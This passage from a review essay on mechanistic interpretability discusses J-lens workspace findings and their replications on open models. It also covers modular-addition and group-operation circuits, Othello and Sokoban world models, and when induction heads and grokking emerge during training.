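Other controls are harder to explain in this way. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed Claude's answers about a passage but not how it continued the passage, whereas a direction that only pushed French words towards the output should have affected both. Nanda also points to a check on the arithmetic experiments that did not use the J-lens. Anthropic estimated the vectors for numbers from average differences between activations, and swapping these vectors worked in the same bands of layers. Intermediate results therefore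 seem to play a part in the model's reasoning, whichever method is used to find them. The controls are much weaker evidence that broadcast is unusually strong, or that the accessible representations form one stream.

### A replication on an open model

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They computed the J-lens from 25 passages, whereas Anthropic used 1,000. In Anthropic's own tests, even ten passages worked almost as well, so the smaller sample probably made little difference.

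| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept to change what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Comparing layers to find a distinct middle band | Similar blocks, but blurrier, and four or five of them |
| Finding and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Recognising the intended word behind a typing error | Replicated |
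| Multi-hop questions | Swapping the intermediate fact had a weak effect, and swapping the answer always did better |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Intermediate results in arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda regards the core claims as replicated, and attributes the failures to a weaker model or possible mistakes by his team. That may be right, but the experiments that failed are the ones that matter most for the claim about reasoning. To see why, suppose a model is asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne. It might combine a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city and get Paris in a single step, without first working out "France". Swapping "France" for another country would still change the answer, because the vectors for France and Paris both contain Frenchness.

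In Claude, swapping the intermediate fact worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which Nanda accepts as evidence against the single-step explanation. In Qwen, swapping the answer worked better throughout. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris really were linked in a single step. The open-model evidence therefore supports the existence of readable shared concepts more than their use as intermediate steps.

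Nanda's own account of the J-space needs fewer assumptions than workspace theory. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" that the later text may or may not require. Many other names could lead to "basketball", and many later computations might use it, so one shared direction for the concept is efficient. A concept used by only one circuit can have a direction that only that circuit uses. He calls the result a cognitive space or working memory, and expresses no strong opinion on whether it resembles a global workspace.

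This account explains most of the swap results without assuming a bottleneck or competition for entry. The best evidence for either is that Claude was less likely to hold a chosen concept at the same moment as a step in an arithmetic problem. A stronger test would fill the J-space with unrelated content and check whether the model then fails at multi-hop questions but still does as well on equally hard tasks that do not need the J-space.

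### Sharp layers and sudden transitions

In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* (The Intrinsic Perspective), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that reportability is built into the measurement and that most of the other findings follow from it. He argues that if a model can report something, it will naturally also use it in reasoning. This goes too far, because Claude could have worked out that a spider has eight legs without ever representing "spider" in the form it would use to say the word. Butlin and colleagues likewise say that nobody could have predicted all the effects of the J-lens vectors from the way the method selects them.

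Hoel's objection about layers is easier to test. The researchers compute the J-lens separately at each layer, so nothing in the method forces different layers to organise concepts alike. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the layers fall into three sharp blocks by how they organise concepts: early layers, a workspace in the middle, and layers that prepare the output. Hoel cites an early analysis by someone at the company Prime Intellect, who ran Anthropic's code on a range of open models and found no such sharp division. Many of these models can also reason in several steps, so if the analysis holds up, multi-step reasoning does not require three sharp blocks.

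A gradual transition would not show that the open models lack a J-space, because a working memory can begin and end gradually. Hoel quotes Anthropic's note that the transition is more gradual in some models and that sampling only some layers makes it look sharper than it is. Hoel adds that the open-model analysis is not an exact replication. Together with Nanda's blurry blocks, the analysis suggests that the sharp division is a feature of one model.

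Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, looked for sudden transitions in 12 open models. Rahbar corrupted sentences to different degrees and trained a probe at every layer to detect facts about them, such as whether they were grammatical. An S-shaped curve then described how the probe's accuracy changed with depth:

accuracy at layer ℓ = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

Here ℓ₀ is the midpoint of the rise, and the index β is its steepness. The average β was 130.0 for ordinary transformers and 68.7 for two Mamba models, which replace attention with a running summary of the text. When Rahbar scrambled the labels the probes were trained on, the average fell from 113.1 to 11.8, so the probes were detecting something real. Rahbar attributes the difference between the two kinds of model to attention, which can carry information between any two positions and so resembles global broadcast.

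β describes how quickly information becomes readable from one layer to the next, whereas workspace theory defines ignition by how the response changes as a stimulus gets stronger, so the index does not measure ignition in the theory's sense. Rahbar predicted that β would rise as the input became clearer, but it didn't do so consistently, and in several models it was highest when much of the input was corrupted. By Rahbar's count, three of the study's four advance predictions failed.

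The numbers are also difficult to interpret. By Rahbar's formula, most of the rise in accuracy takes 4.39/β layers. When β is 130, that is about 0.03 of a layer, which is too short to measure with one probe per layer. The averages may therefore mostly reflect how often the fitted curve came out as a vertical step. In 23% of cases, the curve was so steep that β reached its cap of 300. The gap remained without those cases, at 77.2 against 36.4. But the smaller Mamba model's overall average, 111.5, was higher than those of two of the nine ordinary transformers.

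### What later experiments show about use

In He and Wu's transplant test, ignoring a message, passing it on and combining it with other information should each produce a different output. Anthropic's arithmetic experiment already meets this standard. The researchers replaced 42 with 63, which should produce 49 if the new number was ignored, 63 if it was passed on and 70 if it was combined with other information. The replacement made 70 much more likely. This makes Nanda's failure to reproduce the arithmetic results more important.

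He and Wu have not applied their test to the J-space, but they tried it on a small pretrained transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model named a person and later had to look up that person's code in a table. When the researchers transplanted the internal representation of a different name, the model gave the new name's code from the original table in 71 of 128 cases, up from 12 without the transplant. This shows that a model with no built-in workspace can combine a transplanted representation with other information. But the model had already written the name, so the experiment tests its use of its own text more than any hidden working memory.

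They also trained two models with a backup route alongside the workspace. When the workspace was switched off, these models lost only 22 and 6 of 512 correct answers. But transplanting a message through the workspace changed 76 and 134 answers to the ones expected from combining, so the models used it more than the small losses suggest. Claude may likewise use its J-space in some of the tasks it could still do after Anthropic's ablations, and fall back on another route when the J-space is gone.

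Huang and Wang adapted the J-lens to models that accept images as well as text. In one experiment, they tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 100 photographs, asking a separate question about each of three objects in the photograph without naming the object. A photograph counted as a success if, for all three questions, the name of the object asked about ranked above the other two names in the J-lens readout. The success rate was close to zero in the early layers of the model's language component and rose sharply in its estimated workspace. The rise was much smaller when a plain grey picture replaced the photograph. The question therefore influences which parts of a scene become readable. This resembles the selection that workspace theory requires, but under that theory the current contents of the workspace should also influence what enters next, and the experiment did not vary those contents.

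Huang and Wang then showed the model national flags and tried to change its answers about their countries. In one example, swapping "Canada" for "Australia" using Anthropic's method changed the model's answer about the country but left the capital as Ottawa. They had more success when they replaced the activity along several directions at once. Nearly every capital changed as predicted when they used the five directions per country that best reconstructed the model's state, but fewer than half did when they used the directions for about eight forms of the country's name.

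The high success rate is ambiguous in a way that He and Wu's test would remove. The replacement activity came from a run in which the model saw the Australian flag and was answering the same question about the capital, so it could have contained some of the answer, "Canberra", as well as the country. Huang and Wang reduced this problem by excluding words for the capitals when choosing their directions, but directions for related words might still carry part of the answer. Replacement activity from a question about Australia's currency would be a cleaner test, because passing on that answer would produce "dollar" instead of "Canberra".

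*Pranav Viswanath's Shortform* describes an informal test that supports the distinction between reportable and other representations. Viswanath split concepts such as "secrecy" and "elephant" into a J-space part and the rest, and inserted each part separately into a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model immediately reported the J-space part but denied noticing the other, which still influenced its behaviour. The post gives no success rates, but the pattern in this model, which another company built, matches Anthropic's result.

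### Why the contents are words

Gurnee and colleagues explain the wordlike contents of the J-space by pointing out that a language model can act only by producing words. Nanda suggests how training could bring this about. Many components need to use the same direction for "basketball", but any direction would do. On a single training example, gradient descent may strengthen a fairly arbitrary one. Across many examples in which the model ends up outputting "basketball", small pushes towards that word's output direction would add up while the others cancel out, so the components would come to share that direction.

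The type of input may matter too. A text model receives most concepts as words, so each has an obvious label from the start. In Huang and Wang's models, a concept can arrive as a picture, and it then seems to spread over more words. When Qwen3-VL-8B was given a picture of the Canadian flag, "maple" ranked only 116th in the J-lens readout but was among the five words that contributed most to a reconstruction of the model's state. This spread could explain why swapping one country's name for another was too weak to change the capital the model named.

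A third explanation is the method itself, since the J-lens can only list items from the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that express whole phrases, and Nanda's team found that several tokens meaning "what does this mean" became active on ambiguous sentences, such as puns and lines of verse. Pushing the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise a pun, although deleting them had little effect. These results are preliminary. Nanda suspects that English-centred models have similar contents that the J-lens cannot name with a single token. If so, the J-space looks like a list of words partly because it leaves out anything that no single token expresses.

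Anthropic predicts that a model able to generate images would develop a visual part of its workspace. The same prediction follows from Nanda's account, because the model's components could coordinate around its image outputs, so confirming it would not favour one account over the other. Nobody seems to have tested it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* reports that language and vision models organise their J-spaces in approximately the same way, up to a rotation, and extends the result to video models, but it compares models with each other and does not look for visual contents in one that generates images. Huang and Wang's models accept pictures but produce only text, so on either account their shared contents should still be mostly words.

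## Controlled tasks: does the same problem always produce the same mechanism?

Mechanisms are hard to compare across large language models because nobody can fully explain how even one of them works. Small networks that learn a single task with known rules are much easier to compare. Researchers can train hundreds of them, run each on every possible input, and change one design choice at a time. If two such networks do a task equally well using different mechanisms, neither mechanism is required for it.

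### Adding on a clock face

The most thoroughly studied task is modular addition, which people do when they add hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the total wraps around at 12. A programmer would probably add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total exceeds 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a small transformer that uses angles instead. On an ordinary clock, its method would turn 9 into 270 degrees and 5 into 150 degrees. The total is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2.

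The network learned arithmetic modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It memorised those pairs first, and only much later began to answer the others correctly.

Inside the network, an angle is a point on a circle, given by its cosine and sine. If w is the angle that stands for 1, the number a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa). Two standard identities then give the point for the sum:

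cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Each possible answer c gets a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

The network added up scores from five circles. With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. For example, adding 1 moves the point 14/113 of a turn on one circle and 35/113 of a turn on another. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 on the first circle, where the right answer scores 1, but −0.990 on the second. The network clearly used its circles. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five corresponding frequencies from its output, its performance fell to chance, whereas removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it.

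### Averaging instead of adding angles

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the clock algorithm and described a second one, the pizza algorithm. The pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two numbers being added. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies halfway from the centre towards 7. The numbers 11 and 3 also add up to 2, and their midpoint lies halfway from the centre towards 1. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line between 1 and 7. Each answer has a different line, and the lines divide the clock face into slices like those of a pizza.

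The network in effect doubles the line's angle to get the answer. Either end of the line gives the same answer, since 1 + 1 and 7 + 7 both make 2 on a clock.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint between 10 and 4 is the centre, where all the lines cross. The scores for a candidate answer c show the difference:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

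The extra factor is 1 when the two numbers are equal, 0.5 for 9 and 5, and 0 for 10 and 4. Using several circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues studied a pizza network with a 59-hour clock. The network got 32.8% of answers right when they left it one circle and 91.4% when they left it three. A clock network with three circles got every answer right.

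The design of the network influenced which algorithm it learned. The clock algorithm multiplies a value that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because its weights depend on the input and multiply the information the heads carry. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks, varying a setting from 0, where attention was the same for every input, to 1, where it worked normally. Networks tended to learn the pizza algorithm at low settings and the clock algorithm at high ones. In wider networks, whose MLPs can do more, the shift to clock came at a higher setting.

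Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms. Others, especially deeper ones, arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, so even the circle seems unnecessary.

### One algorithm or two?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) deny that clock and pizza networks use different algorithms. They examined the values that reach the first layer of MLP neurons in hundreds of their own networks and in two that Zhong and colleagues had published. The clock algorithm should place every pair of numbers on the rim of a circle, but in the supposed clock networks the pairs filled a disc, as the midpoints between points on a circle do. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

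Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find a different arrangement in networks that receive the two numbers side by side, without adding or mixing them first. These networks keep both angles, which together give a position on the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a flattened version of that surface, so the researchers count both as members of one family.

This does not explain every difference. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score depends on the gap between the two input numbers, using a scale from 0 to 1 on which higher values mean less dependence. Their pizza network scored 0.17 and their clock network 0.85. The two networks may start from the same disc but process it differently in later steps.

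*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes what the networks share in more general terms. The remainders after division by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify any number below 91. For example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. The networks similarly use circles, each of which narrows the answer to a group of candidates. The right answer is the one that appears in every group.

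McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needs to grow only with the logarithm of the clock's size, assuming that each neuron's response is a simple wave. Most of their trained networks followed this pattern. But networks with one hidden layer and fixed codes for the input numbers learned every possible frequency (29 for a 59-hour clock). Adding a layer, or letting the network learn its own input codes, reduced the number to a handful, but McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

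The training procedure also affects how many neurons carry a computation. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) used many different learning rules to train networks on arithmetic on a 31-hour clock. Every rule that got a network beyond memorising produced the same wave-based computation, and none produced the pizza algorithm. This fits the doughnut result, since these networks received the two numbers side by side. With a standard rule, about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer carried the computation, judging by the strength of their outgoing connections. When Sager and colleagues made the learning signal equally strong for every neuron, the number rose to 254. The networks that spread the computation across more neurons coped better with random deletions, while the others adapted to subtraction about twice as fast. An ablation study could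 therefore give very different impressions of two networks that run the same algorithm.

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (2026), Schiffman looks for the compact part of a network's activity that a task depends on and that other networks share. In transformers that had learned a simple random process, these cores pointed in almost unrelated directions in different networks but encoded the same dynamics. The evidence shows that the networks use these cores and converge on them. It does not establish Schiffman's stronger claim that transformers must compute this way. In modular addition, further training spread the same computation over many redundant copies, so the size of the core depends on when in training it is measured.

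### Combining shuffles

Modular addition is one of many tasks that mathematicians call group operations. Another is combining shuffles. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and the network must work out which single shuffle has the same effect as one shuffle followed by another.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks of two designs on seven groups. They concluded that the networks turn each shuffle into a matrix, a table of numbers, and multiply the matrices. Mathematicians have a complete list of the basic ways to turn the elements of any group into matrices. Six of these are useful for shuffles of five cards. The simplest gives +1 to shuffles that amount to an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest, so it can only halve the number of possible answers. Another uses 4×4 matrices and distinguishes all 120 shuffles.

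Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting values. Most often a network learned two of the six ways, typically the two just described, but some learned others or more than two. None learned the one with the largest matrices. Chughtai and colleagues call this pattern weak universality, meaning that all the networks learn solutions from a common family, but which ones a network learns, how many, and in what order depend partly on chance.

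The even-or-odd rule shows that networks can converge on a structure they don't need. In a later study of the same task, every network had at least two neurons for it. Yet when Chughtai and colleagues deleted it from the one network they studied most closely, the loss rose only from about 0.000002 to 0.0009, and the network still assigned a probability of about 99.9% to the right answer. Deleting the 4×4 matrices raised the loss to 7.55, worse than random guessing.

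*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), the later study by Stander, Yu and colleagues, used the same set-up but found almost no evidence of matrix multiplication. According to Stander and colleagues, the neurons sort shuffles into groups, for instance by which card ends up in first place. Each neuron adds two numbers, one for each shuffle being combined, and they cancel out exactly when the combined shuffle belongs to the neuron's group. Enough of these neurons together narrow the possibilities to one combined shuffle.

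Stander and colleagues tested this account by making a change that should lower the network's loss if the account is right. The network's neurons normally turn negative totals into zero, which discards half of the information about whether the numbers cancelled. They replaced this step with the absolute value, and the average loss over 128 networks fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account does not predict an improvement. Stander and colleagues also showed that their mechanism would produce most of the patterns that Chughtai and colleagues had taken as evidence for matrices.

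Both accounts are consistent with weak universality, because in each of them networks learn mechanisms from a common family. But it is sobering that two teams disagreed about what that family is after examining networks with one hidden layer on all 14,400 possible inputs.

Chance can also determine which of several possible mechanisms dominates. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained several thousand copies of a three-layer transformer to continue a pattern that had appeared earlier in the input, which three different circuits can do. It identified the dominant circuit in each copy by keeping only one circuit at a time and checking which did best alone, then studied how the outcome depended on the starting weights.

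### Game boards and plans

Networks trained on arithmetic receive everything they need in the input. Researchers have also trained networks on tasks where it would help to track something that is never given as input.

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a language model to continue written lists of moves from the board game Othello with legal moves. They never gave it a board or the rules. A legal move in Othello must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so whether a move is legal depends on the current position.

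A probe recovered the board from the model's internal activity with high accuracy. When Li and colleagues altered that activity to match a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position, so the predictions depended on the model's internal representation of the board.

At first, only a non-linear probe could read the board. Linear probes did badly because of how the squares were labelled. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that a linear probe works well if it classifies each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty. This makes sense, because the same rule for legal moves then applies whoever is playing. With these labels, researchers could edit the model's internal board by adding a vector to the residual stream at each layer.

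A later study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), tests whether Othello models use the board they represent. It compares models of different sizes, all trained on more than 20 million simulated games. Probes found the board in a one-layer model, but editing it did not affect the model's moves as expected, whereas editing it in a four-layer model did. The one-layer result may arise because the model has no later stage that could use the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work to seven families of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that such models learn the board.

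Planning can also appear without anyone building it in. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a maze. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced an agent that learned the game by trial and error. The agent received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box on a target, and lost a small amount for every step. It had no built-in model of the game or procedure for searching through future moves.

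In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues used probes on this kind of agent and found internal plans for which way to push each box. By altering a plan, they could steer the agent's behaviour, so the plans help determine its moves. The way the plans develop resembles a search forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, which differs from the methods engineers usually build into such agents.

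The agent's design probably made this easier. Its layers keep the spatial layout of the level and run several times before each move, which suits a search that spreads from square to square. The result shows that planning can emerge in a suitable network, but not that every good Sokoban player must plan this way.

### Accurate predictions without the law

Vafa and colleagues found a contrary case. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), they trained a transformer on planetary paths, and it learned to predict the planets' positions accurately. But accurate prediction does not require knowing why planets move as they do. Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force that pulls each planet towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance.

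Vafa and colleagues used an "inductive bias probe" to find out what the network had learned. They gave the network a small amount of data on a new task, predicting forces, and examined how it extrapolated. A network that had already learned Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples to get the other forces right. This network's extrapolations did not follow Newton's law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates the reasons for the failure, notes that it persisted even in a model the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens.

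An observer could still calculate the force from accurate predictions. If a planet moves 10 units in one interval and 9 in the next, in the same direction, it has slowed by 1 unit per interval, and that change gives the force per unit of mass. The observer can therefore extract information from the network's behaviour that the network itself may not use, as with the lookup table that satisfies the theorems about general agents.

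Kumar and colleagues, who found disordered internals in a network trained to draw a skull, make a related distinction between an adequate representation, which solves the task, and an ideal one. They suspect that training towards a fixed objective usually produces one that is only adequate. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that the flaws in such a representation mostly don't show up when a network is tested only on the kind of data it has already seen.

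### What separates the cases

The table compares what each network trained on with how researchers later tested it.

| Task | Training | Later test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 30% of all pairs | The other pairs, with and without the circles | A general method, which the network uses |
| Othello | Millions of games | Moves after an edit to the internal board | A board, which all but the shallowest networks use |
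| Sokoban | Many puzzle levels | Moves after a change to the internal plan | Plans, which the agent uses |
| Planetary orbits | Paths of planets | Forces, which it had never had to predict | No sign of Newton's law |
| Drawing a skull | One complete picture | Changes to individual weights | Disordered internals |

Variety in the task explains part of the pattern. An adding network that only memorised its training pairs would fail on the 70% of pairs it had never seen, and no list of past games could cover every Othello position. The skull network only had to reproduce one picture, so it faced no new cases where tidier internals would have helped. But the orbit network also had to handle new paths, so variety alone is not enough. The structure also has to be the easiest way to produce the right output. Legal moves in Othello depend closely on the board, whereas a network can continue an ellipse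 without calculating any force.

Capacity also matters, but limiting it does not always have the same effect. Restrictions helped in Nanda and colleagues' adding networks, which kept relying on memorised answers unless training penalised large weights or imposed a similar limit. In Othello, the model with the least capacity was the one that did not use its internal board. For planets, limiting how many past positions the network receives might make curve-fitting harder and computing a force more useful.

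The tests also differ, which may explain much of the apparent conflict. Editing an Othello network's internal board and watching its next move tests the network on the task it was trained for. Having the orbit network predict forces tests whether its knowledge carries over to a different task, which is much harder. Othello models also did less well on the stricter test that Vafa and colleagues used. They tended to extrapolate from which moves were legal next rather than from the full board. An Othello model can therefore use its board to choose moves and still fail to generalise from it when it learns something new. These failures matter in practice, because Vafa and colleagues found that models with better results on their probe also learned related new tasks better.

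None of these experiments changed variety, capacity and the distance of the test one at a time on the same task, so the relative importance of these three factors is still uncertain.

### From small networks to large ones

Small networks can be enough to disprove a claim that a task requires a particular structure. If one network does modular addition correctly using midpoints and another does it correctly with a different arrangement, then modular addition requires neither arrangement, whatever larger networks do. But this result applies only to that task. A large model that performs thousands of tasks with the same weights might still need a given structure.

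Large models might be more uniform than small ones, because a mechanism shared across many tasks is more likely to take a general form. They might also be less uniform, because a large model has room for several mechanisms that do the same job. Experiments with a single task cannot settle this. They are particularly uninformative about workspaces, because a network that only adds numbers has no specialized parts to coordinate.

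Researchers also had advantages in these experiments that they would not have with a model like Claude. They knew the rules of each task, so they knew which circles, boards or plans to look for, and in the arithmetic cases they could check every input. Nanda and colleagues still needed a lot of manual work to explain a one-layer network, and they point out that larger models solve harder tasks with more and bigger circuits. If a language model used an unfamiliar structure instead of the expected one, a probe designed for the expected one might find nothing, as the first linear probes did with Othello.

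## When mechanisms appear during training

Researchers can also study a network during training by saving copies of it, called checkpoints, at intervals. They measure a mechanism and an ability in each checkpoint to see which appears first.

If a checkpoint has the ability but lacks the mechanism, the ability does not require that mechanism. If the mechanism appears first, or both appear together, the ability may require it, but many other explanations remain possible. Similarly, a child who talks before walking does not show that walking requires speech, since children develop many abilities in their first two years.

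### Induction heads

The best-known study of this kind is by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, who followed 34 transformers through training. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. Suppose a model reads "Ada Quill met Ben. Ada", where each word is one token, and has never come across Ada Quill before. Two heads in different layers work together to predict "Quill":

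1. In an earlier layer, a head at each position looks one token back and copies what it finds into the residual stream. At "Quill", the stream now records that the previous token was "Ada".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Ada" searches for a position that records "Ada" as the previous token. It finds "Quill" and raises the score of "Quill" as the next token.

Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones, because the second head in the circuit depends on the first head's output. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so it does not rely on memorised phrases.

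Olsson and colleagues compared when induction heads form with when models develop in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, so a more negative score means that the model makes better use of what it has read. In models of every size with more than one layer, most of the improvement came in a short period early in training, and the induction heads formed in the same period. The change was large enough to make a visible bump in the training loss.

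Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might carry out most in-context learning in large models. Experiments that removed or shifted the heads gave them causal evidence for this in small models, but they described their evidence for large models as mainly correlational.

### Why the change is sudden

Induction heads appear suddenly during training, apparently without a sudden cause. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a minimal transformer with 19 adjustable quantities, three of which grow large and together form the induction head. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, likewise identified three interacting parts whose combination produces the abrupt change. If the circuit's effect were the product of three strengths, raising each fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, would raise the effect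 125-fold, from 0.001 to 0.125.

Evidence from training data supports the same conclusion. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) finds that the training examples that contribute most to induction heads are spread evenly over training. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the period when the heads normally appear.

The timing is also surprisingly regular. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings predict it:

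number of updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Here B is the number of passages the model processes before each weight update, and C is the length of a passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 passages of the same length, it gives about 780 updates, or 407 million tokens. The formula held for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

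This regularity makes agreement across model sizes weaker evidence. If a large model and a small one use the same settings, their induction heads should form at about the same point in training. Any other ability whose timing depends on those settings would then appear alongside the heads in both models, even if it didn't use them.

### Which data produce the mechanism, and whether it lasts

A model forms induction heads only if copying helps it predict its training text. Aoyama and colleagues found none in models trained on passages of 16 tokens or fewer, or on longer passages of which only 30% contained naturally repeated pairs of tokens. In experiments with artificial languages, whether induction heads formed depended mostly on how often pairs recurred and how reliably the first token of a pair predicted the second. For example, if a different surname followed "Ada" each time, looking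 back at the last one would not help the model predict the next.

Stephanie Chan and colleagues had reached a related result in 2022 with networks that learned to label images. According to Aoyama and colleagues, Chan's team found that in-context learning was more likely when similar items came in clusters, examples within a class varied, and class membership changed. These properties also made the networks rely less on facts stored in their weights. Both in-context learning and learning stored in the weights thrived when a few labels were very common and most were rare, as with words in a language.

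In 2023 Aaditya Singh and colleagues reported that in-context learning can also fade after it emerges in a transformer, as further training leads the network to rely on information stored in its weights instead. If a network keeps improving on its training task while it loses a mechanism, it evidently did not need that mechanism for the task.

In larger language models, the ability to continue repeated patterns may persist while the parts that provide it change. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined ten checkpoints from each of three models with about a billion active parameters. All three could continue repeated patterns early in training, but the attention heads that did this at first overlapped by only about a third with those that did it at the end. In OLMoE, one of the three models, the two strongest early heads initially gave the correct earlier token more than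 150 times as much attention as an arbitrary one. By the end, the ratios were 3 and 1. Ablation showed that some heads that had lost this attention pattern no longer contributed to the ability, while others still helped by detecting repeated tokens.

So the ability to continue a pattern does not depend on any particular head, though it may still depend on having some heads of this kind. A claim that a structure is required has to specify whether it means a particular component or any component that does the same job, because the same checkpoints can support opposite answers for the two.

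### Crediting the wrong mechanism

In-context learning also commonly means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. After "hot → cold, tall → short, wet →", a model should answer "dry". *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracks this ability during the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and accuracy on such tasks began to rise at about the same time. This timing looks like good evidence that induction heads perform the tasks.

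But accuracy kept rising throughout training, while the induction heads stopped getting stronger or weakened slightly. From around step 16,000, a different set of heads, called function-vector heads, grew steadily. They carry information about which task the examples illustrate, such as giving opposites. Aoyama and colleagues cite evidence that the model uses these heads, not induction heads, to learn from examples, so looking only at when the ability began would have identified the wrong mechanism.

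Induction heads may still matter indirectly. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* concludes that function-vector heads evolve from induction heads, so induction heads could contribute during training even if the finished model no longer needs them for these tasks. Checkpoints can suggest such a history, but showing that function-vector heads could not have formed without induction heads would take an experiment that blocks induction heads.

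### Grokking and progress measures

A mechanism can also form well before the ability appears. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described "grokking", in which small transformers learned their training problems perfectly and then, after a long period with little apparent progress, suddenly began to solve new ones. The clock-arithmetic network that Nanda and colleagues studied did this, generalising only after about 10,000 passes through its training pairs.

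Nanda and colleagues knew that the finished network places numbers on five circles, so they could look for the circles in earlier checkpoints. They used two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before the ability appears. The restricted loss is the network's loss when researchers keep only the circles, and it falls as the circles become able to do the sum alone. The excluded loss is the loss when researchers remove only the circles, and it measures how much the network depends on them.

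Both measures improved steadily before the jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases, in which the network memorises, then builds the circles, then discards what it memorised. The jump comes in the last phase, when the general method is already in place. For example, suppose that for some new pair the circles put the right answer 4 points ahead, but leftover memorised connections put a wrong answer 6 points ahead, so the network gets the sum wrong. A penalty on large weights gradually shrinks the leftovers, and once their contribution falls below 4 points, the network gets the sum right.

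A sudden ability therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a mechanism formed suddenly. These progress measures also require hindsight, because researchers can't calculate either loss without knowing which five frequencies the finished network uses.

Xu tested a measure that needs less prior knowledge. It estimates how many directions a head's output varies along, and equals 1 if all the variation is along one direction and 10 if it is spread evenly over ten. In Pythia's strongest induction head, the measure rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens of training. The head still barely matched patterns at 1.07 billion tokens, but matched them strongly by the next checkpoint, at 6.3 billion. In all ten induction heads that Xu examined, the measure rose before or as the head formed. It also rose in heads that went on to do other jobs, so it can help detect that a head is specialising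 but can't identify the job.

### Two-step questions

Multi-hop reasoning is closer to what a workspace is supposed to do, and it can develop through something like grokking. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes experiments in which a circuit that memorises answers gradually gives way to one that generalises. At the same time, the intermediate facts form distinct clusters in the middle layers.

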